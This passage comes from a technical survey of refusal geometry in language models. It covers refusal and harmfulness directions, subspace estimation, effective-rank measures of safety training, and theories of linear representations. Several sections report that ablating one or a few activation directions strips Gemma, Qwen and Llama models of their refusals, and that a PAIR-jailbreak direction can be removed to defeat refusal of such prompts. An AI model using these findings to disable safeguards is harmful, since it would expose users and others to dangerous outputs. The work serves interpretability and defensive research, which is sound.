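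Category-specific latents included some for harassment, drawing requests and audio transcription requests. The shared latents are harder to label. Joad and colleagues had GPT-4 label each latent from the prompts that activated it most, and the labels changed with the dataset. One latent appeared to represent harmful public messages in the combined data, but requests involving unsupported media in a set of prompts about the model's abilities. It may represent something common to both, such as an expectation that the model will decline, or it may have several unrelated meanings.

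### Harmfulness and refusal

Researchers usually find the refusal direction by comparing harmful requests that a model refuses with harmless ones that it answers, so the two groups differ in both harmfulness and refusal. Joad and colleagues also compared refused harmless requests with answered harmless ones, so that only refusal differed. In Gemma, this new direction had a cosine of only about 0.1 with the usual one. Repeated estimates of the new direction had an average cosine of 0.77 with each other, so noise is not the main reason for the mismatch. On another set of prompts, the cosine between the new and usual directions was higher, about 0.39. Much of the usual direction may therefore reflect harmfulness.

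*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that a general refusal direction aligns less well with the direction for over-refusal than with the direction for harmful requests. It also took more principal components to account for 80% of the variance in activations on wrongly refused requests than on harmful ones. This could mean that over-refusal is more complex, or that the wrongly refused requests were more varied, because the measure includes every difference between prompts.

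Zhao and colleagues found that at the end of the request, activations cluster by whether the request is harmful, while at the end of the full prompt, they cluster by whether the model refuses. They acknowledge that the second clustering could still reflect the model's judgment of harmfulness, because a model that wrongly refuses a harmless request may have misjudged it as harmful.

To test this, they computed a harmfulness direction at the end of the request and a refusal direction after it. Adding either direction made Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates could not tell the two apart. They needed a task in which recognising harm and producing words of refusal would lead to opposite answers. They therefore followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Their examples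 show what happened:

| Request | Intervention | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Making a cake | None | No |
| Making a cake | Harmfulness direction added | Certainly |
| Making a cake | Refusal direction added | No |
| Making a bomb | None | Certainly |
| Making a bomb | Harmfulness direction subtracted | No |
| Making a bomb | Refusal direction added | No |

The last row is the strongest evidence that the refusal direction does not represent harm. If it did, adding it to a harmful request should have made "Certainly" even more likely, but the model answered that the request could not cause harm.

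A reader of the researchers' summary on the forum LessWrong objected that "No" is an answer to the question, so the direction had failed to produce a refusal. Zhao and colleagues replied that the name describes what the direction does, which is mainly to trigger words that mean refusal in context. They expect that a model steered this way, if not told to choose between two answers, would sometimes decline and sometimes answer with something like "No". Kazei similarly concludes that in Qwen3-1.7B, the direction for refusals due to lack of knowledge represents a late commitment to certain opening words rather than a general awareness of what the model knows. The name "refusal direction" may be too broad in both cases.

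Harmfulness seems to vary more than refusal. Zhao and colleagues report that harmfulness directions differ between categories of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent. *Death by a Thousand Directions* (2025) trained a separate linear probe for each of many subcategories of harm and took the singular value decomposition of the probes' directions. These directions spanned a low-rank subspace with one dominant direction, so the subcategories are related but not identical.

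In ordinary use, too, the refusal signal was weak on some jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals), but the harmfulness signal remained. Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness signal in Qwen2 to build a detector that was correct on 75% of jailbreak prompts that relied on persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a dedicated safety classifier. *HARC* (2026) treats the separation as a weakness and fine-tunes models to couple the two directions.

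### Subspaces from a classifier's gradients

A linear probe can provide only one direction, because its score changes fastest in the same direction everywhere. A nonlinear classifier can be sensitive to different directions for different prompts. In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, Winninger uses this property to estimate a whole subspace. The method trains a nonlinear classifier f to distinguish activations on harmful requests from those on harmless ones. At each activation xᵢ, the gradient ∇f(xᵢ) points in the direction in which the classifier's score rises fastest. The average gradient outer product (AGOP) combines these gradients into one matrix:

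M = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

For any direction v,

vᵀMv = (1/n) Σᵢ (v·∇f(xᵢ))²

The right-hand side is the average squared slope of the score along v. The top eigenvector of M maximizes this average, and the next eigenvector maximizes it among directions orthogonal to the first. If the score depends on the activation only through its components along k directions, every gradient lies in their span, and M has at most k nonzero eigenvalues. The top eigenvectors therefore span the subspace to which the score is most sensitive, on average. Principal component analysis instead finds the directions in which the activations vary most, whether or not they affect the score.

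The earlier model refuses weapons requests at (1, 0) and privacy requests at (0, 1) because either coordinate alone can exceed the threshold. A classifier that has learned this rule has a gradient along (1, 0) near the weapons requests and along (0, 1) near the privacy requests. With equal numbers of each and gradients of length one, M has two eigenvalues of ½, which correctly indicates two dimensions. The difference in means would give only the direction (1, 1). In the model that adds its two coordinates, every gradient points along (1, 1), so M has rank one even though that model has a two-dimensional concept cone.

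RFM stands for Recursive Feature Machine, the procedure that trains the classifier. The classifier scores a new activation by its similarity to the training activations, and similarity falls with the distance

√((u − v)ᵀM(u − v))

where u and v are two activations. Differences along steep directions thus count for more. After each round, the procedure recomputes M and retrains the classifier with the new distances. Winninger starts M from a linear probe combined with the main directions of variation in the activations. A start from the probe alone would have rank one, and every later M would have rank one as well.

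The training data were 500 pairs of similarly worded harmful and harmless requests in English, French, Chinese and Japanese. As with the difference in means, removing one direction was not enough in the larger Qwen3 models. Qwen3 8B answered 20% of harmful requests with one direction removed, 62% with three and 73% with five, and its MMLU score stayed about the same. In Qwen3 14B, removing five directions raised the share only to 19%, and the MMLU score dropped for reasons Winninger could not explain.

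These results suggest that larger models represent refusal in more dimensions, which is consistent with the cones in Qwen2.5. But the results come from only a few models, and the number of directions depends on the method. Five directions from Wollschläger and colleagues' cone search raised the share in Qwen3 8B to only 34%. In addition, the classifier learned to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, not refused requests from answered ones, so some of its directions may represent harmfulness instead of refusal.

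Adding the directions had different effects from removing them. Adding the first eigenvector made Qwen3 8B refuse harmless requests. The second did so for some requests but soon made the model write nonsense, and the third, fourth and fifth had no clear effect. The directions therefore do not form a concept cone, in which every direction must increase refusal when added. One possible explanation for the difference is that the weaker directions carry information that later layers can use to rebuild the refusal signal once the main direction is removed. Winninger leaves open whether the difference reflects the real geometry or a mistake in the implementation.

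### Several mechanisms or one control

These results have three possible interpretations. A model might have several mechanisms that can each cause a refusal on their own. It might have one mechanism with several inputs, such as signs of harm, missing information or a task beyond the model's abilities. Or its later layers might contain a single control that an experimenter can affect through many directions, including some the model seldom uses.

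The refusals that remained in Gemma after the safety direction was removed suggest several mechanisms, but one mechanism with several inputs would also produce them if missing information alone could bring an incomplete request over the threshold for refusal. Representationally independent directions are also compatible with one mechanism, since it could sum their effects. Joad and colleagues cite a stronger reason to suspect separate mechanisms, which is that Prakash and colleagues found refusal latents that stay inactive until an experimenter suppresses earlier ones. Such backups would explain why removing one direction sometimes has so little effect.

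Zhao and colleagues' experiment with "Certainly" and "No" most directly supports the idea that refusal has several inputs. It shows that a model can represent harmfulness separately from refusal, and that changing the representation of harmfulness also changes refusal. The category-specific latents also fit this idea, as does the finding that harmfulness directions vary more than refusal directions.

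The 11 different directions give nearly identical trade-offs, as one would expect if they all acted on a single control. Wang and Miehling's result for safety refusals also supports a single control, as does the interaction between orthogonal directions in later layers. Concept cones are consistent with it too, but they can't distinguish between the three accounts because all three allow them. However, the directions must also affect the reply by some other route, because the reasons the model gives depend on which direction is used.

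The accounts of several inputs and a shared control are compatible, because the first describes earlier layers and the second describes later ones. Together they explain most of the results for safety refusals in models of up to about 9 billion parameters. The larger Qwen3 models are harder to explain, because removing a single direction leaves nearly all their refusals in place. A more decisive experiment would remove one input direction in an early layer, then restore the later refusal component to its original value. If refusals returned for every input tested, the inputs would all be acting through that component, whereas any that did not return would show that the model has another route to refusal.

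## Rank measurements before and after safety training

The experiments in the last two sections used fully trained models. Researchers can also compare a model's activations before and after safety training and count the directions in which they change. One direction would describe the whole change if training moved the activations for every harmful request the same way, but it would take at least two if training moved those for weapons requests one way and those for privacy requests another.

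The comparison starts from a difference matrix M. The researcher runs the same n prompts through the base model and the aligned model, and subtracts the activations at one layer and token. Row i of M is

mᵢ = h_aligned(xᵢ) − h_base(xᵢ)

With 200 prompts and a width of 4,096, M is a 200 × 4,096 matrix. Its ordinary rank is nearly always 200, the maximum, so researchers summarise its singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σ_q instead. The result depends heavily on which summary they choose.

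### Three measures of rank

Threshold effective rank is the number of directions that together account for a chosen share τ of the matrix's squared size. It is the smallest k for which

σ₁² + … + σₖ² ≥ τ (σ₁² + … + σ_q²)

Stable rank divides the total squared size by the part that belongs to the strongest direction:

stable rank = (σ₁² + … + σ_q²) / σ₁²

Entropy-based effective rank comes from Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*. They wanted a measure that varies continuously, because ordinary rank jumps between whole numbers and standard optimisation methods can't minimise it. They turn the singular values into shares that add up to one, and take the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

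pᵢ = σᵢ / (σ₁ + … + σ_q)

entropy-based rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Suppose a matrix has singular values 10, 3 and 1. Their squares are 100, 9 and 1, which add up to 110. The first direction accounts for 90.9% of this total and the first two for 99.1%, so the threshold effective rank is 1 at 90% but 2 at 95%. The stable rank is 110/100, or 1.10. For the entropy-based rank, the singular values' shares of their sum are 0.71, 0.21 and 0.07. The entropy of these shares is 0.76, and the rank is its exponential, about 2.1.

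All three measures lie between 1 and the ordinary rank. They don't depend on scale, so multiplying every singular value by a thousand leaves them unchanged. A low rank therefore doesn't measure how much training changed the activations.

The measures differ most in how they treat weak directions. Real difference matrices have many of these, so it is instructive to add 100 singular values of 0.3 to the example:

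| Measure | 10, 3, 1 | 10, 3, 1 and 100 values of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rank | 3 | 103 |
| Threshold effective rank, 90% | 1 | 2 |
| Threshold effective rank, 95% | 2 | 37 |
| Stable rank | 1.10 | 1.19 |
| Entropy-based effective rank | 2.1 | 55 |
| The same, with squared singular values | 1.4 | 2.5 |

The rank measured with a threshold can jump when the threshold changes slightly. The three strongest directions account for 92% of the squared size, so a 90% threshold excludes all the weak ones, while a 95% threshold includes 34 of them.

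Stable rank depends mainly on how far the strongest direction exceeds the rest. In *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices*, Ipsen and Saibaba (2024) give the example of a matrix whose singular values halve at every step (1, ½, ¼ and so on). Its stable rank stays below 4/3 however many singular values it has. They also prove that small changes to a matrix can't change its stable rank abruptly. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) applies stable rank to the activation changes that refusal training produces.

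In Roy and Vetterli's version, the entropy-based measure is the most sensitive to weak directions, but not all authors use that version. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) normalises eigenvalues instead of singular values. For a covariance matrix, the eigenvalues are proportional to the squared singular values of the centred data, and squaring makes weak directions count for much less. In the table, this choice alone lowers the result from 55 to 2.5. *Optimal Estimation of Schatten Norms of a rectangular Matrix* (2021) describes families of such measures, with a parameter that controls how much weak directions count. These measures all equal the ordinary rank when the non-zero singular values are equal, and disagree more as the values become less even.

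### Overlap between subspaces

Rank gives the number of directions but doesn't identify them. For example, two kinds of refusal could each occupy a plane, and these planes could coincide, share only a line or be orthogonal. Principal angles distinguish these cases. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later one is the smallest angle between directions orthogonal to those already chosen in their respective subspaces.

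To compute the angles, put orthogonal unit vectors that generate each subspace into the columns of two matrices, A and B. The singular values of AᵀB are the cosines of the principal angles. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, add up the squared cosines to compare parts of a model's attention layers. Dividing by the number of dimensions k gives a score between 0 and 1:

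overlap = (cos²θ₁ + … + cos²θₖ) / k

For example, suppose (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) span one plane, and (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8) span another. The planes share a line, so the first cosine is 1. The second is 0.6. The overlap is the mean of their squares, (1 + 0.36)/2 = 0.68.

Two random k-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space have an average overlap of k/d, because the squared cosine between two random directions averages 1/d. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives a chance level of 4/5,120, or 0.00078, for four-dimensional subspaces in a model 5,120 wide, and confirms it by simulation. A variance formula from Yamagiwa and colleagues implies a standard deviation of about 0.0003 around that average.

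Almost any two subspaces of real activations overlap more than chance would predict. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, subspaces that represent a model's persona overlapped by an average of 0.513 between domains such as medicine and code, more than 650 times the chance level. But the overlap was 0.801 for writing style and 0.455 for topic. Comparing the persona overlap with that of other concepts is therefore much more informative than comparing it with chance.

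Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026) measured the overlap between five kinds of refusal, including refusals over copyright, deception and sexual content, in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*. They gave a model each request twice, once with an instruction to comply and once with an instruction to follow safety policies strictly, and took the difference between the activations. They then removed the two directions most correlated with the model's choice between the words "REFUSE" and "COMPLY", and estimated a plane for each kind of refusal from what was left. The average overlap between these planes was 0.27 in Gemma 2 9B, 0.33 in Mistral 7B and 0.67 in Llama 3 8B, compared with a chance level of about 0.0005.

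The different kinds of refusal therefore seem to share more than the final decision. But some of the overlap may come from the method, because the same two instructions accompany the requests in every category. Overlap also did not reliably predict the effects of interventions. Removing one category's subspace sometimes had a strong effect on a category with little overlap and a weak effect on one with a lot.

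### Extra safety training for Llama 3.1 8B

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse a range of jailbreaks. The model had already had safety training, so they measured the effect of further training rather than the whole difference between a base model and an aligned one. They trained one copy with supervised fine-tuning and another with direct preference optimisation (DPO), using 1,300 harmful and 1,300 harmless prompts. The average harmfulness score of replies to jailbreaks fell from 0.65 to 0.05.

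Instead of analysing the matrix of differences directly, they fitted a linear map to the change. If x is an activation before training and T(x) is the activation for the same prompt afterwards, they chose the matrix W and vector b that minimise the average of

‖T(x) − (Wx + b)‖²

If training had no effect, W would be the identity matrix I and b would be zero. W − I therefore represents the part of the change that depends on the prompt. Pan and colleagues took the singular value decomposition of that matrix and computed its effective rank at several thresholds.

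The rank of W − I is a different quantity from the rank of M. If training added the same vector to every activation, M would have a rank of one, but b would account for the whole change and W − I would be zero. The singular values of W − I also show how strongly the map would change an activation in each direction, even if real activations hardly vary in that direction. Each row of W contains 4,096 numbers, more than there were prompts in the training set. Many maps could therefore fit the same activations equally well, so the measured rank may depend on which one the fitting procedure produces.

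Under supervised fine-tuning, the effective rank was 1 in the first ten layers at every threshold. It rose to a peak around layer 20 and returned to 1 at the last of the 32 layers. With DPO, the rank was still rising at the last layer. Pan and colleagues interpret the low rank in early layers as a sign that safety training neither introduces nor strengthens directions there. The rank alone can't show this, because it doesn't measure the size of the change.

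The paper attributes the difference at the last layer to DPO's training pairs, which lead to more varied replies. The supervised targets suggest a simpler version of this explanation, because the paper's appendix describes them as labels that classed each prompt as safe or unsafe. A model that only has to choose between two labels needs little more than one direction just before its output, so the return to rank 1 may reflect the form of the answers more than anything about refusal.

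### The dominant direction and the smaller ones

Pan and colleagues used the first singular direction at each layer, which they call the dominant direction, as a linear classifier. In later layers it predicted refusal about as accurately as a probe vector based on the method of Arditi and colleagues, but in early layers the probe vector was more accurate. The best of the first 100 singular directions came closer than the dominant direction to the probe's accuracy in early layers, even though all 100 had a cosine near zero with the probe vector. Pan and colleagues conclude that the probe combines several safety directions. This is plausible, but the best of 100 directions will score well partly by chance, and the earlier comparison of filters and patterns showed that classifiers can point in very different directions and still detect the same thing.

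To interpret individual directions, the researchers used relevance propagation, which works backwards through the network to divide an activation's component along a direction among the prompt words that contributed to it. At layer 14, the dominant direction depended mainly on words for harmful subjects. Weaker directions depended on features of particular jailbreaks. One responded to hypothetical and fictional framing, and another to mentions of ChatGPT, which are common in role-playing jailbreaks. The dominant component at layer 25 tended to be reduced by the fictional-framing direction and increased by the ChatGPT direction.

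An intervention tested one of these interpretations. The sixth direction at layer 14 responded to prompts that combined an imaginary scenario with a demand for an eager opening phrase, a pattern typical of a jailbreak method called PAIR. When this direction was removed while the model wrote its replies, the model could no longer refuse PAIR prompts but still refused other jailbreaks. Removing the dominant direction at layer 25 eliminated the fine-tuned model's refusals. Neither intervention did much general damage. Perplexity on ordinary instructions, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose from 6.59 to 7.32 and 7.04 respectively, compared with 7.10 before fine-tuning.

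These results are consistent with the account in which refusal has several inputs and a shared control. The smaller directions seem to represent evidence about the kind of prompt, and the dominant direction seems to represent the decision. Tracing relevance from layer to layer gives results that are also consistent with this account. In early layers, a direction draws on several directions in the layer before it. After about layer 15, the dominant direction comes mostly from the dominant direction in the previous layer, and its predictions become more confident without becoming more accurate.

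### Safety training compared with other tasks

A low rank would be more interesting if it were peculiar to safety. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned four copies of Gemma 3 1B, an instruction-tuned model, on different tasks. One copy learned to refuse harmful requests, while the others learned logical inference, school mathematics and calling software tools. Chopra subtracted the activations before training from those after it, subtracted the average difference, and computed how much of the remaining variance the strongest direction explained:

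| Task | Layer 7 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | 89% | 20% |
| Logical inference | 79% | 33% |
| School mathematics | 68% | 17% |
| Calling tools | 75% | 18% |

The change was concentrated in early layers and spread out in late ones for all four tasks. The effective rank of 1 that Pan and colleagues found in early layers may therefore be a general feature of fine-tuning. Safety training had the most concentrated change at layer 7. But with one model and one training run per task, the difference from 79% is weak evidence that safety training is special.

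Chopra's activations also show why one should report the size of the change as well as its rank. The cosine between the activations before and after safety training was 0.998 at layer 7 and 0.980 at layer 22. The change at layer 7 was highly concentrated, but it was also very small.

### How the chat template inflates the rank

When researchers compare a base model with an aligned one, they normally run the aligned model with its chat template and the base model on raw text. Subtracting one model's activations from the other's therefore mixes the effect of training with the effect of formatting. Nakamura (2026), in *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, measured how much this matters in Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B.

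For each family, Nakamura ran the base and aligned models on 200 harmful requests and 200 harmless factual questions, with and without the aligned model's template. The activations came from the last token of the prompt. Four difference matrices separate the two effects:

- The naive matrix subtracts the base model without the template from the aligned model with it.
- The template-controlled matrix uses the template for both models.
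- The within-aligned matrix subtracts the aligned model without the template from the same model with it, so it contains only the effect of formatting.
- The difference-in-differences matrix takes the template-controlled differences for harmful requests and subtracts their average for harmless questions.

The threshold effective ranks at 95%, averaged over layers, were approximately as follows for the harmful requests:

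| Matrix | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 46 | 34 | 34 |
| Template-controlled | 12 | 17 | 16 |
| Within-aligned | 54 | 60 | 40 |
| Difference-in-differences | 41 | 43 | 59 |

The mismatch in templates inflated the rank by a factor of 3.9 in Llama, 2.0 in Gemma and 2.2 in Qwen, probably because the naive matrix compares different tokens. The last token is the same marker for every prompt when the template is used, but without the template it is part of the request and varies between prompts, which adds variation unrelated to training. The within-aligned matrix has the same mismatch inside a single model, and its rank is high in all three families.

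Using the template for both models removes this mismatch but doesn't fully isolate the effect of safety training. The aligned model has learned what the template's markers mean, whereas the base model may process them as unfamiliar text. The template-controlled matrix therefore still reflects what the aligned model has learned about conversations in general.

The averages also hide large differences between layers. In Qwen, the template-controlled rank was 5 at layer 13, 19 at layer 18 and 49 at layer 24. These figures varied little between resamples of the prompts, so sampling noise can't explain the rise.

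### Why centring raises the rank

Nakamura centred the template-controlled matrices by subtracting the average row from every row, which raised their effective ranks from 12–17 to 76–80. The ranks rose because threshold effective rank measures shares of a total, and the average row had accounted for most of that total.

Write each row as the average row m̄ plus a remainder rᵢ. Because the remainders add up to zero, the total squared size splits into two parts:

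Σ‖mᵢ‖² = n‖m̄‖² + Σ‖rᵢ‖²

Suppose that the average row accounts for 94% of the total, and that the other 6% is spread evenly over 80 directions orthogonal to it, or 0.075% each. Before centring, the average row's direction and 14 of the others together account for just over 95%, so the effective rank is 15. Centring leaves only the 80 equal directions, and it takes 76 of them to reach 95% of the remaining total, so the effective rank rises to 76. These invented numbers are close to the measured ones, and they involve no change in the 80 weaker directions.

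The other measures change in the same way. In this example, the stable rank rises from 1.06 to 80. Ipsen and Saibaba prove a closely related result, that deleting one dominant column from a matrix can increase its stable rank but never its ordinary rank.

When the threshold was lowered to 80%, the uncentred rank in the middle layers fell to 1 in Llama and Gemma, and to about 1.2 in Qwen. Most of the change between the base and aligned models is therefore a single shift that all the prompts share. That shift is not specific to safety, since the harmless questions show it too. It may also be hard to interpret. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined the average difference between the base and chat versions of three models, and mostly found no clearer sign of chat training in it than in a baseline.

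Centred and uncentred ranks answer different questions. The uncentred rank asks how many directions describe the whole change, while the centred rank asks how many describe the way the change varies between prompts. Published figures are comparable only if they treat the shared shift in the same way:

| Study | Models compared | Shared shift | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Aligned model before and after extra safety training | Absorbed by b | Rank 1 in early layers, with a peak near layer 20 |
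| Chopra | Aligned model before and after refusal training | Subtracted | Strongest direction explains 89% at layer 7 and 20% at layer 22 |
| Nakamura | Base and aligned models | Included | Rank 12 to 17 |
| Nakamura | Base and aligned models | Subtracted | Rank 76 to 80 |

Nakamura notes that the many directions left after centring are consistent with concept cones. But the harmful requests covered topics from cybercrime to fraud, and training may have changed how the model represents these topics for reasons unrelated to refusal, so the 76 to 80 directions can't all be assumed to concern refusal. The figure may also depend on the number of prompts, because a centred matrix with 200 rows can't have a rank above 199. Nakamura tested for this only before centring, when the rank at one middle layer of Llama was levelling off, at 9 with 50 prompts, 16 with 100 and 17 with 200. The centred rank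 might still grow with more prompts.

### Recovering the refusal direction

If safety training mainly added the refusal direction, the strongest direction of the difference matrix should match it. Nakamura compared the two, using the aligned model's difference in means between harmful and harmless prompts as the refusal direction. The absolute cosines, averaged over layers, were:

| Matrix | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
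|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Template-controlled | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Difference-in-differences | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.50 |

Controlling for the template corrected the rank but hardly changed the cosine, because the shared shift still dominated the strongest direction. Subtracting the average for harmless questions removed most of that shift, and the cosine rose to between 0.50 and 0.86.

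The calculation itself accounts for part of this agreement. Let a₊ and a₋ be the aligned model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts, and b₊ and b₋ the base model's. The average row of the difference-in-differences matrix is

(a₊ − b₊) − (a₋ − b₋) = (a₊ − a₋) − (b₊ − b₋)

The first bracket on the right is the refusal direction before scaling. The average row therefore contains the refusal direction by construction, and only the base model's difference between harmful and harmless prompts can make it point elsewhere. A high cosine implies that this difference was small or pointed along the same line, but it is not independent evidence that safety training created the direction. In Qwen, the lower cosine could mean that the base model already separated the prompts in another direction, or that the rows varied too much for their average to dominate.

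### Singular values and causal effects

Nakamura tested whether the directions with the largest singular values in the template-controlled matrix were also the most important for refusal. Nakamura removed these directions from the aligned models' activations in a band of middle layers and counted how many of 100 new harmful requests the models refused. Without any intervention, the models refused 96% to 99% of the requests.

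In Gemma, removing the single strongest direction was enough to eliminate nearly all refusals. This direction's average cosine with the refusal direction was only 0.39, so a moderate cosine doesn't imply a weak effect. The other two models needed more directions:

| Directions removed | Refusals, Llama 3.1 8B | Refusals, Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 92% |
| 3 | 80% | 54% |
| 5 | 92% | 24% |
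| 10 | 66% | 6% |
| 20 | 10% | 1% |
| 50 | 3% | 1% |

Refusals in Llama rose again when the number of directions removed increased from three to five. The 95% confidence intervals, 71–87% and 85–96%, overlap slightly, so some of the rise may be chance. Removing one direction at a time gave clearer evidence. The model refused 84% of requests without the first direction, 99% without the second, and 94% without the third, fourth or fifth. The 99% rate was slightly higher than with no intervention, so removing the second direction alone did not reduce refusals, even though it accounts for more of the difference between the base and aligned models than the third, fourth or fifth.

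A singular value measures how much the activations differ between the two models, not how strongly later layers respond to the difference. Training could produce a large change in tone or formatting that doesn't affect refusal, and a small change that determines whether the model refuses. Nakamura therefore recommends measuring refusal across a range of k values instead of judging importance from the singular values.

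Removing random subspaces of the same dimension usually left refusal almost intact. The lowest refusal rate was 87%, in Llama. As with single directions, this control is weaker than it looks. A reply counted as a refusal if it contained any of 15 key phrases. Nakamura reports that a model-based judge agreed with this method on 150 Llama replies, but also describes seven replies that contained such a phrase and still complied, so the true refusal rates may be slightly lower.

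### What a low rank leaves open

Low rank is common outside safety. Nakamura computed the same measure for the contrasts between English and French and between questions and statements. In Llama and Gemma, these had effective ranks of about 31 to 37, compared with 12 and 17 for safety. The safety ranks were lower by a factor of 1.9 to 2.7, but all of these ranks are below or just above 1% of the model's width. The template-controlled change on harmless questions was also low-rank, at about 24 in Llama, 34 in Gemma and 18 in Qwen. Harmful requests may have lower ranks partly because the aligned model answers most of them in the same way, with a refusal.

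A low rank also describes only the result of a computation. The difference matrix would have a low rank even if many attention heads and MLP layers jointly detected harmful requests through a complicated, nonlinear computation, as long as they added the result to the residual stream along a few directions.

The rank also does not predict how easily an intervention can disrupt the trained behaviour. To test this, Nakamura trained a small network with 20 inputs and 128 hidden units on a simple classification task, then added a "safety" rule that it must always output 0 when three particular inputs are all above 1. Nakamura added the rule either by steering along one direction, by fine-tuning, or by fine-tuning with an extra term that rewards a higher rank. The measured ranks were about 1, 22 and 42 to 51 respectively, so the measure does track how widely a change is spread.

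Networks trained with the extra term at strengths of 5 and 50 had nearly the same effective rank, about 51 of 128. The network trained at strength 5 still followed the rule every time with its 40 strongest directions removed, and even with 80 removed. The network trained at strength 50 followed it in only 71% of cases with nothing removed, and in only 10% with 40 removed. Two networks with nearly the same rank can therefore differ greatly in how robustly they follow a rule, and training a model to have a higher rank would not by itself make its refusals harder to disrupt.

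## Training experiments on why refusal is low-dimensional

Rank measurements show that safety training changes activations mostly along a few directions. Theoretical work partly explains this, because in simplified models gradient descent tends to give a concept the same direction in every context. Experiments on a small open model suggest a more specific cause: the refusals in training data often begin with the same word.

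### Why training aligns a concept's directions

In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues study a simplified form of next-token prediction. They assume a set of yes-or-no concepts, such as royal and female, with a different token for every combination. A text settles some concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles that the next word is royal but not whether it is female. The probabilities of the open concepts depend only on the settled ones. As in Park and colleagues' theory, the model computes probabilities from the products of text vectors f(d) and token vectors g(c).

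Their first result concerns texts that leave a concept open. Suppose the model has learned the same odds of female against male in all such texts, whatever the other concepts are. Then

f(d)·(g(queen) − g(king)) = f(d)·(g(woman) − g(man))

for each of these texts, so the two differences have the same projection onto the space that the f(d) vectors span. The condition holds if the concepts are independent, but real concepts often aren't.

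The second result doesn't need equal odds. If a text makes clear that the next word is female, the probability of "king" should be zero. The model can approach zero but never reach it, so gradient descent keeps increasing f(d)·(g(queen) − g(king)). Jiang and colleagues study this part of the problem alone, using one text vector for "female" and one for "male". If these two vectors stay fixed, the difference between the word vectors in every pair converges to the same direction, the one that separates the two text vectors by the widest margin. If the text vectors are also trained, and all the vectors start out orthogonal and equally long, the difference between the text vectors converges to that direction too. In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosines were about 0.97 or higher. Llama 2 showed the same kind of alignment, but it was much weaker.

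These proofs describe the limit of endless training. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, solve for the whole course of training in an even simpler case. They measure the cosine between a concept's directions in two contexts, such as the direction from circles to squares among red shapes and the same direction among blue ones. Their exact solution assumes:

- two yes-or-no concepts, with equal numbers of examples of all four combinations;
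- a linear network whose output layer is always the best one for its current activations;
- symmetric data, in which the effects of shape, colour and their interaction are orthogonal.

Let ν be the squared size of the part of the shape difference that reverses with colour, divided by the squared size of the part that doesn't. The cosine between the two directions is then (1 − ν)/(1 + ν). If νₓ is this ratio in the inputs and ν_y the ratio in the training targets, a network with one hidden layer ends with

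cosine = (1 − √(νₓν_y)) / (1 + √(νₓν_y))

For example, νₓ = 0.25 and ν_y = 0.04 correspond to cosines of 0.6 in the inputs and 0.92 in the targets. The trained network has a cosine of 0.82, and one with nine hidden layers would reach 0.91. The cosine can also exceed its final value during training, and the smaller the initial weights, the closer its peak comes to 1.

If ν_y is zero, the final cosine is 1 whatever the inputs are. Refusal training would resemble this case if every harmful request had the same target reply. The directions for weapons requests and privacy requests would then become parallel. The result is weaker in nonlinear networks. With ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, a ν_y of zero guarantees a cosine of 1 only if νₓ is at most 1.

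Yang and colleagues also prove that ReLU and one other type of nonlinear step can weaken the alignment but not strengthen it. They tested this in Gemma 4 E2B by replacing the nonlinear step in the last MLP with the identity function. Alignment improved for all 18 translation concepts they tested, such as English to Spanish, and probe accuracy rose by about one percentage point on average. Neither theory models safety training.

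### From identical openings to a low rank

In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets derives a link between the wording of refusals and their rank. The derivation starts from the loss on the first token of the reply. Let h be the last-layer activation just before the reply, wₖ the output vector of token k, and pₖ the probability the model gives that token. If the training reply begins with token r, the cross-entropy loss is

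loss = −log p_r = −w_r·h + log Σₖ exp(wₖ·h)

apart from constant terms in the scores. Its gradient with respect to h is

gradient = −w_r + Σₖ pₖwₖ

Gradient descent pushes h towards w_r and away from the average of the output vectors weighted by the model's current predictions. If every refusal begins with "I", w_r is the same for all prompts, so the pushes are nearly parallel unless the model's predictions differ greatly between prompts.

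Suppose "I" has the output vector (1, 0), "Sure" has (0, 1) and "Here" has (0, −1). Before training, the model gives almost all probability to "Sure" and "Here", split 60/40 for one harmful request and 40/60 for another. Training the model to begin both replies with "I" pushes the activations along (1, −0.2) and (1, 0.2), which have a cosine of 0.92. If the second reply began with "Here" instead, as in "Here's why I cannot help", the second push would be (0, −0.8) and the cosine would be only 0.20. The stable rank of the two pushes, which is their total squared length divided by their total squared length along the strongest direction, would rise from 1.04 to 1.53.

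For N prompts, the gradients form the matrix

G = (P − E)Wᵀ

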